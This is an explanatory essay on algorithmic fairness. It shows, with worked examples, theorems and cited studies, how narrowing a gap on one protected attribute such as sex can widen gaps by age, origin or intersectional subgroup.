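# How optimising fairness for one attribute can create disparities in another

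## What does it mean for a fairness measure to fail as a proxy?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and how to correct systems that treat some groups worse than others. Developers often correct for one characteristic at a time. For example, they might measure the difference in how a system treats men and women, then adjust the system until that difference is small. The same adjustment can make the system treat other groups, such as old and young people, less equally, and nobody will know unless someone measures that difference too.

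*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports an example of this with chest X-rays. The researchers trained a neural network to detect five conditions on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 images, and scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For consolidation, in which fluid or other matter fills the air spaces of the lung, the AUC was 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women, a gap of 0.088. The researchers then trained the network again with a penalty that grew with the difference between its average errors on men and women. The gap fell to 0.016, but the differences between age groups widened.

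The evidence in this case is thin. The sex gap comes from a test set of 234 images; on a validation set of roughly 45,000, it was only 0.006 before any attempt to reduce it. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the same penalty roughly doubled the sex gap, from 0.030 to 0.059. The X-ray model illustrates the failure but provides little evidence of how common it is.

### Fairness criteria

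A diagnostic model usually informs a decision about how to distribute benefits or burdens, such as jobs, donor organs or fraud investigations. An allocation system is any procedure that distributes them. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. A fairness criterion is a measurable condition that a system must meet across the groups defined by a protected attribute. The gap is the difference between two groups on the chosen measure. A mitigation is any change to the data, training or decision rule that aims to reduce the gap.

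Four common fairness criteria use the same four counts, which make up a confusion matrix. Suppose a tax office picks returns to audit from two groups of 100 people each. The figures are invented, but the formulas are those in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit of a real model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
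|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (audited, return wrong) | TP | 30 | 20 |
| False positives (audited, return correct) | FP | 18 | 12 |
| False negatives (not audited, return wrong) | FN | 10 | 10 |
| True negatives (not audited, return correct) | TN | 42 | 58 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / total | 48% | 32% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 17% |
| False positive share | FP / total | 18% | 12% |
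| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Equal selection rates, which many papers call statistical parity, require only that the office audit the same proportion of each group. The false positive rate is the proportion of people with correct returns whom the office audits, which is 30% in group A and 17% in group B. The false positive share divides the number of wrongly audited people by the size of the whole group, so it also depends on how many correct returns the group files. The false discovery rate is the proportion of audited people whose returns were correct. It is three in eight for both groups, so the system is fair by this measure but unfair by the other three.

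The conflict in the table arises because the groups have different base rates, with 40% of returns wrong in one and 30% in the other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate and FNR is the share of true cases that the system misses. Two groups with equal false discovery rates but unequal base rates therefore cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a risk score cannot mean the same thing in each group and also have the same average across groups for both true cases and non-cases.

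When there are more than two groups, the gap between them has to be defined. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the attributes, so that sex and race with two values each give four groups, and defines the gap as the largest difference between any two of them. These combined groups, such as non-white women, are called intersectional subgroups.

### Goodhart's law

Each of these numbers is a proxy for something broader. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness has no single natural definition; people create each working definition when they write it down as a rule or an equation. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) makes the same point about metrics in general, and retells the case of a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Accidental injuries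 and colonoscopies were among its best predictors. The records contained only stroke diagnoses, not strokes themselves, and the model had largely learned who goes to the doctor.

The gap on one attribute is a proxy in two ways, because it uses one fairness criterion to stand in for several possible criteria and one attribute to stand in for many. When a gap between sexes closes and a gap between age groups opens, the problem is that one attribute was standing in for others.

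The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries had targeted quantities that had a stable relation to inflation. Thomas and Uminsky write that in most cases the relation then broke down. The paper's publisher, the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

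Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, and the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a coach who drafts a basketball team on height alone.
- Extremal: hard selection on the proxy leads to unusual cases, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
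- Causal: the regulator intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the intervention itself breaks the link with the goal.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the regulator's choice of proxy.

All four can describe a fairness measure that covers one attribute, but they explain different things. A team that trains fifty models and keeps the one with the smallest sex gap should expect regressional error, meaning that the chosen model will be less fair overall than its sex gap suggests. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the proxy is the goal plus random noise, choosing high scorers still improves the goal on average. Regressional error is therefore a better explanation for a smaller improvement in fairness than expected than for a widening gap in a second attribute.

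The extremal and causal variants fit that outcome more closely. Among ordinary models, a small sex gap may well go with small gaps elsewhere, but that relationship may not hold for a model trained to bring the sex gap to zero. And if the designer sets separate cut-offs for men and women, the sex gap becomes whatever the designer chose and no longer indicates how the system treats anyone else. The adversarial variant needs a person with a motive, such as a vendor who must pass an audit by sex and has no reason to care about age. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an error that matches the single-attribute case almost exactly, in which the goal depends on several factors and the metric captures only some of them. They treat this error as aggravating the regressional and extremal kinds.

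### Displacement

Displacement is the widening of one gap as a result of reducing another. To state it exactly, fix a fairness criterion and write G(a, S, P) for the gap on attribute a when system S decides about population P. Let S₀ be the system without the mitigation and S₁ the system with it. Displacement has occurred if:

1. the gap on the targeted attribute t shrinks: G(t, S₁, P) < G(t, S₀, P);
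2. the gap on some other attribute or subgroup u widens: G(u, S₁, P) > G(u, S₀, P);
3. both comparisons use the same S₀ and the same P.

*Talking Trees* (2025), for example, used a language model to build decision trees from data on school performance. The model's instructions were to protect gender, and they deliberately left out a second protected feature, the parents' education. Gender bias fell, but bias by parental education rose.

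The phenomenon has several names. Cherepanova and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "debiasing paradox" for cases where a correction harms a small group it did not account for. In its example, being a woman and caring for children can each lower a salary, so correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for children.

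"Bias spillover" is the most common alternative to the term "displacement", but it is broader. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) adopts a definition of it as "the unintended alteration of behavior on one social axis when mitigating another". This includes improvements, which are the opposite of displacement. For example, in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, researchers adjusted decision thresholds to equalise error rates for one demographic variable at a time. Fairness improved on every variable they measured, although F1, a common accuracy score, fell by an average of 0.06.

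Displacement does not always make a system less fair overall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. If a sex gap falls by ten points and an age gap rises by one, many people would accept the exchange. Whether displacement amounts to the strong form depends on how much each gap matters, which the definition does not specify.

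### What displacement is not

A gap that an auditor finds after a mitigation may have existed before it. Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training of a face recognition model so that it would separate women's faces more sharply, then tested it on photographs sorted by race. It was right for 92.1% of Indian faces and 85.6% of Asian faces, a gap of 6.5 points. The unmodified model already had a gap of 4.5 points, so at most two points are new. It is doubtful that even those were displaced from sex to race, because the sex gap may never have closed for new faces. It shrank on the validation photographs (from 6.3 points to 1.4) but grew on test photographs of people the model had not seen (from 4.2 to 8.1).

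Populations also change. If a city corrects its model on one batch of applications and measures the gaps on a later batch, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-fraud model, the change in the gaps reflects both the correction and the different applicants. Separating the two effects requires running the uncorrected model on the later batch too.

A conflict between two criteria for the same attribute can look like displacement in a results table. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* reports reducing the excess of false alarms among women in a pneumonia detector, after which the gap between men and women in sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, had widened. Both gaps are between men and women, so a third group need not be any worse off. This is the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues analysed, or a related one.

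*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for fairness that a system achieves by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worst. Levelling down concerns the groups defined by the targeted attribute, while displacement concerns everyone else, and one mitigation can do both. The X-ray model came close to levelling down, since its sex gap narrowed by 0.072, of which 0.061 was a loss for men and 0.011 a gain for women. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid treatment, threshold adjustments sometimes narrowed the gap between Black and White patients while raising both groups' false positive rates.

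A widening gap, like a narrowing one, can result from one group's gain or another's loss. Suppose a company hires 40% of its younger applicants and 30% of its older ones, and a correction for sex widens the age gap from 10 points to 15. The rate for younger applicants may have risen to 45% while the rate for older ones stayed at 30%, or the rate for older applicants may have fallen to 25% while the rate for younger ones stayed at 40%. Both count as displacement, but older applicants are hired less often than before only in the second case. A gap can also widen when every group does worse. In the face recognition test, accuracy fell for all four racial groups, by 2.6 points for Indian faces and by 4.0 to 4.6 points for the others. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an audit needs to give each group's rate before and after the correction.

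Bias mitigation often lowers the advantaged group's selection rate. Chen and colleagues tested eight mitigation methods on tabular data such as income and credit records. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. They describe the pattern as zero-sum. Men who lose a favourable decision this way also belong to age and ethnic groups, so their losses count towards the gaps between those groups too.

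## Why does closing one gap open another?

Suppose a college has 400 places for 1,000 applicants. Its original decisions favour men over women and native-born applicants over foreign-born ones. The college wants to admit men and women at the same rate. The table uses invented figures to show two ways to do this.

| | Applicants | Original | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born men | 400 | 200 (50%) | 190 (47.5%) | 160 (40%) |
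| Foreign-born men | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Native-born women | 300 | 105 (35%) | 140 (46.7%) | 120 (40%) |
| Foreign-born women | 200 | 55 (27.5%) | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) |
| Gap by sex | | 16 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap by origin | | 11.9 points | 23.8 points | 0 |

There are 500 men and 500 women, so equal rates mean 200 places for each sex. Both plans move 40 places from men to women. Plan A takes 30 of them from foreign-born men and gives 35 to native-born women, which doubles the gap by origin. Plan B takes all 40 from native-born men and gives 25 to foreign-born women, which closes the gap by origin as well.

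The gap by origin depends only on F, the number of foreign-born applicants the college admits. It equals (400 − F)/700 − F/300, so each place that passes from a native-born applicant to a foreign-born one lowers it by about 0.48 percentage points. Men and women can have equal admission rates at any F from 0 to 300. The admission rate for native-born applicants is 57 points higher than the rate for foreign-born applicants when F is 0, and 86 points lower when F is 300. Equal rates by sex therefore don't determine the gap by origin, which will depend on whatever else the college optimises, such as test scores.

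When the college only replaces men with women, the gap by origin widens if and only if foreign-born men lose more places than foreign-born women gain. Plan A widens the gap because foreign-born men lose 30 places and foreign-born women gain 5.

Plan B closes both gaps because it gives all four subgroups the same rate. A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so if every subgroup is at 40%, every larger group is too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) states this result for any number of attributes, and notes that equal rates for the larger groups do not guarantee equal rates for the subgroups. For example, the college could also close both gaps by admitting 100 native-born men, all 100 foreign-born men, 180 native-born women and 20 foreign-born women. Men, women, native-born and foreign-born applicants would each have a rate of 40%, but foreign-born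 men would have a rate of 100% and foreign-born women 10%.

### A fixed number of places

Because the college has exactly 400 places, the changes across the four subgroups must sum to zero. Under Plan A they are −10, −30, +35 and +5. Each place a woman gains comes from a man, but the fixed total doesn't determine whether that man is native-born or foreign-born.

Displacement can happen even when places are not scarce. If the college could add places, it could raise the women's rate to the men's 48% by admitting 80 more women, and nobody would lose a place. But if all 80 were native-born, the gap by origin would widen to 23.3 points, almost as much as under Plan A, though foreign-born applicants would fall behind only in relative terms.

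A classifier that labels income or credit records does not have to fill a fixed number of places, but correcting it can have much the same effect as if it did. When Chen and colleagues extended their tests to 12 tasks with two protected attributes each, the seven methods they could apply showed the same zero-sum pattern as with one attribute. They contrast this with earlier research on images and text, in which bias mitigation typically hurt the most privileged group without helping the least privileged.

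### People near the cut-off

Most selection systems rank people by a score and accept those above a cut-off. Suppose the college's score is the probability that an applicant will succeed, and it wants equal admission rates for men and women while losing as little accuracy as possible. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that the best rule is a separate cut-off for each sex. The college would reject the lowest-scoring admitted men and accept the highest-scoring rejected women.

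Reversing decisions on applicants near the cut-off reduces expected accuracy the least. With an original cut-off of 0.5, reversing the decision on an applicant whose probability of a positive outcome is p lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.04 for an applicant at 0.52 and 0.8 for one at 0.9.

The gap by origin depends on who is near the cut-off. If many foreign-born men scored just above it and many native-born women just below, the most accurate correction would look like Plan A, even if the college had never recorded where anyone was born. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct and that the college measures fairness by selection rates. It also holds when the number of places is fixed.

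### Correlated attributes

In the college example, 40% of the women are foreign-born, compared with 20% of the men, so moving places from men to women tends to help foreign-born applicants. If the college picked 40 admitted men and 40 rejected women at random and gave the men's places to the women, on average about 7 foreign-born men would lose places and 17 foreign-born women would gain them. The gap by origin would fall from 11.9 points to about 7. If foreign-born applicants were mostly men, the same swap could easily widen the gap.

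A study of healthcare classifiers by Dang and colleagues, cited by Paraschou and colleagues, found that the side effects of a correction depended on the method and, above all, on how the attributes were correlated. The side effects can be much smaller than the improvement. In *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025), correcting for gender in a smile-detection system cut the gender gap in selection rates by 0.189 and raised the age gap by 0.033.

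Correlation can also hide which group is worst off. *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2021) distinguishes two forms of the debiasing paradox. In the weak form, which an earlier study of electoral quotas observed, correcting for one attribute makes an already under-represented subgroup even rarer among those selected. In the strong form, this happens to the most under-represented subgroup.

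They demonstrate the strong form with a model of an imaginary population. Each individual has a colour, green or orange, which the selectors consider, and a shape, star or circle, which they ignore. True quality follows the same normal distribution in every group, with a standard deviation of 1. The selectors misjudge it by adding 0.5 for anyone green and subtracting 1.5 for any star. Half the population is green and half orange, but 80% of green individuals are stars, compared with 20% of orange ones.

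The average error in perceived quality is −0.7 for green individuals and −0.3 for orange ones. Green individuals therefore seem to suffer from bias against their colour, although the colour bias is in their favour, because most of them are stars. This kind of reversal between whole groups and their subgroups is known as Simpson's paradox. Selectors who look only at colour will introduce a quota for green individuals. If there is one place for every five people, the model gives these selection rates:

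| | Share of population | Without quota | With quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Green stars | 40% | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Orange stars | 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota closes the gap by colour and also narrows the gap between circles and stars, from 29 points to 23, so separate audits by colour and by shape would both show an improvement. But orange stars, who already had the lowest rate, lose about a third of their places, while green circles, who had the highest, gain places. The gap between these two subgroups widens from 47 points to 58.

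The preprint of *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) derives a condition for the strong form. Let b be the bonus for being green, d the penalty for being a star, and f the share of orange individuals who are stars. The paradox arises when d > b/(1 − 2f). In the example, b/(1 − 2f) is 0.83, well below the penalty of 1.5. As f approaches 0.5, the two attributes become uncorrelated and the penalty needed grows without limit. The condition is approximate because it compares group averages, while selection depends on the top of each distribution.

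The model also assumes that the biases stay constant and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the quota. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that real quotas can have other effects, such as raising the quality of majority candidates.

Evidence from real data is weaker. The preprint simulates a quota for women in the best-paid jobs among 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago. Men who worked part-time, already under-represented in those jobs, became even more so, which is the weak form. The preprint's only example of the strong form from real data is doubtful. It reports that a quota for Russian students from smaller cities would reduce the representation of poorer students from those cities. But such a quota lowers the cut-off for everyone from a smaller city, so none of them should lose a place. The 2021 article leaves the real data sets out of its main text.

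### Corrections that work through proxies

To apply quotas or separate cut-offs, a system must use each applicant's sex when it makes a decision. Discrimination law often restricts this, so some developers use sex only to train the model and withhold it afterwards. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. A model trained this way can equalise outcomes for men and women only by using other features that correlate with sex.

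Researchers illustrated the problem with invented hiring data on 2,000 people. Women in the data average 5 years of work experience and men average 11. Past employers considered only experience, and the chance of an offer passed 50% at about ten years. Women also tend to have longer hair, which had no effect on past hiring. The researchers applied an existing disparate learning process, and the resulting model favoured long hair, which brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost offers because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

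The researchers then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were within 1% of each other, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The correction changed 43 students from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

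An applicant's country was one clue to their sex, because the balance of men and women differed between countries. The correction may therefore have shifted places between nationalities. Lipton and colleagues counted the reversed decisions by sex, not by country, so the experiment shows that the correction harmed some women, but not whether it widened the gap between nationalities.

The harm to women in these examples depends on features that only partly reveal sex. If the features revealed it completely, a sufficiently flexible model could infer each applicant's sex and, in effect, apply separate cut-offs for men and women. Openly using separate cut-offs worked better on the admissions data. With the disparate learning process, the women's admission rate reached at most 77.6% of the men's. With separate cut-offs, it reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and roughly 100% if accuracy fell by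 up to one per cent more.

Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each sex, and the designer can ensure that no woman loses a place. But foreign-born men have no such protection, and rejecting them may reduce the system's overall performance least. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) takes the hair-length result as a sign that methods that minimise a disparity without regard to its causes may aggravate the injustice they are meant to correct.

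### A rule for small changes

Many models learn by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps to reduce some quantity. The gradient of a gap lists how fast the gap grows as each parameter increases. Write θ for the parameters, η for the step size, and ∇A and ∇B for the gradients of gaps A and B. A step that reduces gap A as fast as possible replaces θ with θ − η∇A, and its effect on gap B is:

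B(θ − η∇A) ≈ B(θ) − η(∇A · ∇B)

The inner product ∇A · ∇B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is negative, reducing gap A widens gap B. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) defines two objectives as conflicting when this product is negative, but its objectives are accuracy, equal prediction errors and fair allocation rather than fairness for different protected attributes. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) applies the same test to medical models with several sensitive attributes.

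The college example shows where such a conflict comes from. If the college could adjust the number of places in each of the four subgroups separately, the inner product of the two gradients would be zero. The steepest way to close the gap by sex would take 20 places from each subgroup of men and give 20 to each subgroup of women, which would leave the gap by origin at 11.9 points.

A real model rarely has such separate controls. Suppose it has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit moves three places from foreign-born men to native-born women. Raising the second by one unit moves one place from native-born men to foreign-born women. In percentage points, the gradient of the sex gap is (−1.2, −0.4) and the gradient of the origin gap is (1.43, −0.48), so their inner product is −1.52. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the sex gap narrows it by 1.6 points and widens the origin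 gap by about 1.5. After ten steps the sex gap is closed and the origin gap has reached 27 points. Gradient descent changes the first parameter more because each unit of it narrows the sex gap three times as much as a unit of the second.

PCGrad, one remedy that Wang and Chen test, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another. Here, applying it to the step for the sex gap would move equal numbers of places through the two parameters and leave the origin gap unchanged. The sex gap would then take about 28 steps to close instead of 10. The designers can do this only if they measure the origin gap.

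The rule is reliable only for small steps. In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) studied how training a model on one task affects its performance on another. Their analysis includes terms for curvature, meaning how quickly the gradients change, and these terms grow with the square of the step size. A large step can therefore widen gap B even when the inner product is slightly positive. Fifty and colleagues take a trial step for one task and measure the change in the other task's error, instead of relying on the inner product.

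Selection rates change only when somebody crosses the cut-off, so training methods usually replace the gap with a smoother quantity. The rule predicts changes in that quantity rather than in the gap itself.

### When displacement is forced

Displacement is forced when every available way of reducing one gap widens another, and only permitted when at least one way does not. In the college example, requiring equal rates for men and women only permits displacement, because Plan B avoids it. An accuracy floor, a minimum standard of performance that the corrected system must meet, can rule out Plan B.

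Suppose the college ranks applicants by test score. Thirty of the foreign-born men it admitted are one point above the cut-off, and the other ten are far above it. The native-born men who might lose their places are five points above it. Among rejected women, the best native-born candidates are one point below the cut-off and the best foreign-born candidates are five points below. If m foreign-born men lose places and w foreign-born women gain them, swapping 40 men for 40 women lowers the admitted group's total score by 240 − 4(m − w) points, for m up to 30.

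The gap by origin widens when m is greater than w, which is also when the loss is below 240 points. The effect of the floor therefore depends on how large a loss it allows:

- Below 120 points, the college cannot equalise the rates of men and women at all.
- From 120 to 239 points, it can do so only by widening the gap by origin.
- From 240 points, it can avoid widening the gap by origin, though nothing obliges it to.
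- From 340 points, it can afford Plan B.

Conflicting constraints can have the same effect without an accuracy floor. Suppose the college has promised that none of the 200 native-born men it admitted will lose his place. To admit equal numbers of men and women, it must then reject all 40 foreign-born men. The gap by origin then widens unless all 40 places go to foreign-born women, in which case it stays the same.

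In an example from *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019), twelve candidates, two men and two women from each of three racial groups, compete for four committee seats. The four highest scorers are two white men and two white women, with a total score of 388, so a quota for equal numbers of men and women doesn't change the selection. Also requiring at least one white, one Black and one Asian member lowers the best possible total to 373. If an accuracy requirement set the minimum total above 373, no committee could meet both quotas.

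The committee that scores 373 leaves out the two highest-scoring women and the two highest-scoring Black candidates. Another committee meets the same quotas with a score of 372 and includes the highest-scoring woman and the highest-scoring Black candidate. An algorithm that maximises the total score will choose the first committee because it scores one point more.

With many candidates and overlapping groups, it can be hard to tell whether a set of quotas can be met. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They report that standard software still solves reasonably large cases quickly in practice.

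The distinction also applies to small changes in a model, where it depends on the gradients of the objectives. If only two gaps matter, some small change narrows one without widening the other, unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Adding accuracy as a third objective rules out more changes. A model is called Pareto stationary when no small change improves every objective at once, so any small change that improves one objective leaves at least one other no better.

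On some real data, closing one gap need not open another. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) searched for the best compromises between accuracy, fairness by gender and fairness by race on Adult Income, a standard data set for predicting who earns a high income. It found no conflict between fairness by gender and fairness by race, but notes that other data sets could differ.

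Corrections for single attributes can even help intersectional subgroups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* measured calibration error, which is how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies, in two hospital datasets. Correcting for attributes separately lowered the average error across subgroups from 0.083 to 0.074 in one dataset and from 0.111 to 0.086 in the other. Correcting for the subgroups directly lowered it further, to 0.065 and 0.080. These are averages, so an individual subgroup may still have become worse off. However, in experiments that Paraschou and colleagues cite, correcting for one attribute reduced fairness for others in 57.5% of cases on average.

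## What do theorems about incomplete measures imply for fairness?

The college in the last section could close its gap by sex without widening its gap by origin, so displacement was avoidable there. Researchers in AI safety have studied the more general question of when optimising a measure that leaves something out must do harm. A gap on one attribute is such a measure, although their theorems are not about fairness.

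### An objective with missing parts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and the objective covers only J of them. The model assumes that:

- the person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises;
- resources are limited, so that a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute;
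- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the objective rises with every attribute it covers and ignores the rest, and the machine pushes it as high as the resources allow.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective. That would raise the objective, so the state could not have been final.

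This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition for serious harm: for any level of utility u, however low, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, one of the possible states with utility of at least u scores highest on the objective. The same trade as before produces a state with a higher score, provided the ignored attribute can fall far enough. Once the machine exceeds the highest score possible with utility of at least u, utility must be below u. Conversely, if the condition fails for some u, the machine can maximise some incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to u or above.

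Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can be negative, a machine that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective covered.

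### From attributes to groups

The theorems apply to fairness if each group's treatment counts as one attribute. Suppose a clinic has 200 appointments for four groups of 100 patients. The table uses invented figures to show two ways of giving men and women the same number of appointments.

| | Original | Older men to younger women | Younger men to older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 65 | 65 | 45 |
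| Older men | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| Younger women | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Older women | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Gap by sex | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap by age | 10 points | 30 points | 10 points, reversed |

If the clinic's objective were simply to see as many women as possible, the first theorem would apply directly. All 200 appointments would go to women and none to men. (The model has no ceiling on an attribute, but the clinic does. With 250 appointments, it would have 50 left for men.)

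A gap is different because its best value is zero. Once men and women have equal rates, moving another appointment from a man to a woman opens a gap in the other direction. The trade that both proofs rely on then no longer improves the objective, so it doesn't follow that the ignored groups end up with nothing.

A weaker conclusion still holds, that the objective doesn't protect the groups it leaves out. As in the college example, equal rates for men and women don't determine the gap by age. The clinic could give every appointment to younger patients and still have no gap by sex.

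Minimising the gap by sex doesn't push the clinic towards that outcome, but a second goal might. Suppose the clinic also wants as few missed appointments as possible, and younger patients are more likely to turn up. The best plan with equal rates for men and women is then to see all the younger patients and none of the older ones. This isn't an instance of the theorem, because an older patient who turns up still counts towards the objective, but the result for older patients is the same as the theorem's result for an ignored attribute. The pressure to exclude them comes from the goal of reducing missed appointments, which the clinic can still pursue after the gap by sex has closed.

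How bad that outcome is depends on the utility function. If utility were the sum of the four groups' rates, it would be the same under every plan, because the clinic always has 200 appointments. If it were the sum of the logarithms of the rates, a fall from 2% to 1% would be as bad as a fall from 80% to 40%, and utility would drop without limit as any group's rate approached zero. The second theorem predicts unlimited harm only if completely excluding a group counts as unboundedly bad, as it does under the sum of logarithms.

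Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out, so that every gain in the objective is a gain in utility. The clinic could do this by keeping 110 appointments for younger patients and 90 for older ones while it closes the gap by sex. The clinic would have to know which groups to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this the hard part, since the list of things to leave unchanged may be long and partly unknown.

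The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. If the intervals are short enough, this guarantees an improvement, but only if the machine never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Rewarding the measured task

Economists had reached a related conclusion about people thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with limited time who earns a bonus for scores may neglect what they leave out.

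Suppose the school cannot measure the second task at all and the teacher is indifferent to risk. The best bonus for each unit of measured performance is then:

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on the tested skill, and B₂ is the same for the untested skill. C₁₂ is how much effort on one skill raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the untested skill rises as the teacher does more of it. The bonus should be smaller than B₁ if the skills compete for the teacher's time, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, which makes C₁₂ negative.

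Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. In this model, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder finds an hour spent on speed as burdensome as an hour spent on care, any bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care. A fixed wage is then better, provided the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

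A developer whose contract depends on the gap between men and women is in a similar position to the teacher. Some work on that gap, such as collecting more accurate records for everyone, probably makes other gaps easier to close. Other work, such as setting separate cut-offs for men and women, does nothing for older people. The formula implies that a target for one gap is safer when developers meet it through the first kind of work.

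The multitask result predicts more directly that a developer will neglect the gap by age than that the gap will widen. If the developer stops working on that gap, it may stay as it was. The case for setting no target is also weaker here than in the building example, because an organisation that records people's ages can measure the neglected gap.

### Equal on each attribute, unequal in every subgroup

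Adding the missing attributes to the measure may not be enough because, as the college example showed, equal rates on each attribute can hide unequal subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case. A population contains equal numbers of Black men, white men, Black women and white women, and a system accepts only Black men and white women.

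| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by sex and by race would each find no gap, although every subgroup is either entirely accepted or entirely rejected. If half of each subgroup deserves acceptance, false positive rates show the same pattern. The example shows how much a measure can miss, but it doesn't show displacement, because there is no earlier system to compare with.

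The measure misses so much because the number of subgroups grows faster than the number of attributes. Sex and race, with two values each, define four subgroups. If the overall acceptance rate is fixed, the four subgroup rates can vary in three independent ways. Requiring equal rates by sex removes one of these, and requiring equal rates by race removes another, which leaves one. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 subgroups, and requiring equal rates on all ten still leaves 1,013 independent ways for the subgroup rates to differ.

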